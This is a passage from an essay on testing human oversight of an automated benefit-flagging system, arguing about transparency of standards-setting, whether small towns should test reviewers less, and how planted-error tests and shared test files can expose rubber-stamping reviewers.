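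The case for openness is strong because choosing an acceptable rate of missed errors means deciding how many people may suffer a wrongful decision, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. Benefit recipients are unlikely to sit on a standards committee, and even reading the German edition of the draft costs at least €105.20. Companies may reasonably want some confidentiality when they discuss their own products, but that doesn't require hiding who the experts work for.

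### Whether small deployers should test less

A town with 1,000 benefit recipients could use the same model as the city. The town would get about 50 flags a year, 38 of them wrong, and might have one part-time reviewer. Sixty planted errors would be more than all the wrong flags she sees in a year.

Langer and colleagues take the burden on small organisations seriously. A small business without a compliance department may not know what it has to prove, and might give up a useful system as a result. The law already lets small companies provide their technical documentation in a simplified form. It would also be odd to demand an elaborate test of the lighter oversight that the EDPS accepts for lower-risk processing.

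One argument against lighter testing for small deployers is that a recipient who loses her rent money is harmed just as much in a small town as in a large one. A small office may also need more testing, because it has no second reviewer to notice the first one's habits and too few cases to reveal a pattern. And if small deployers could decide for themselves how much evidence is enough, almost any arrangement would pass.

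Both sides have a point, but low stakes justify a lighter test in an organisation of any size, whereas a small budget justifies finding a cheaper way to get the evidence. AESIA adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more verification and governance it needs, which weakens some claims for leniency.

A small town needs about as many test cases as a large city to measure a reviewer's detection rate with the same precision. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%, so the test doesn't show that she meets an 80% standard. But if she catches only 1 of 20, her true rate is very probably below 24%. A short test can therefore expose rubber-stamping, though not distinguish decent oversight from good oversight.

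The software company could do most of the expensive work by preparing one set of test files, with agreed answers, for all its customers. If twenty small towns each used 20 of these files, they would have 400 results between them, enough to compare two screen designs or find a type of error that most reviewers miss. Each town would still need its own result, because a good average in the other nineteen towns doesn't help a recipient whose reviewer approves everything.
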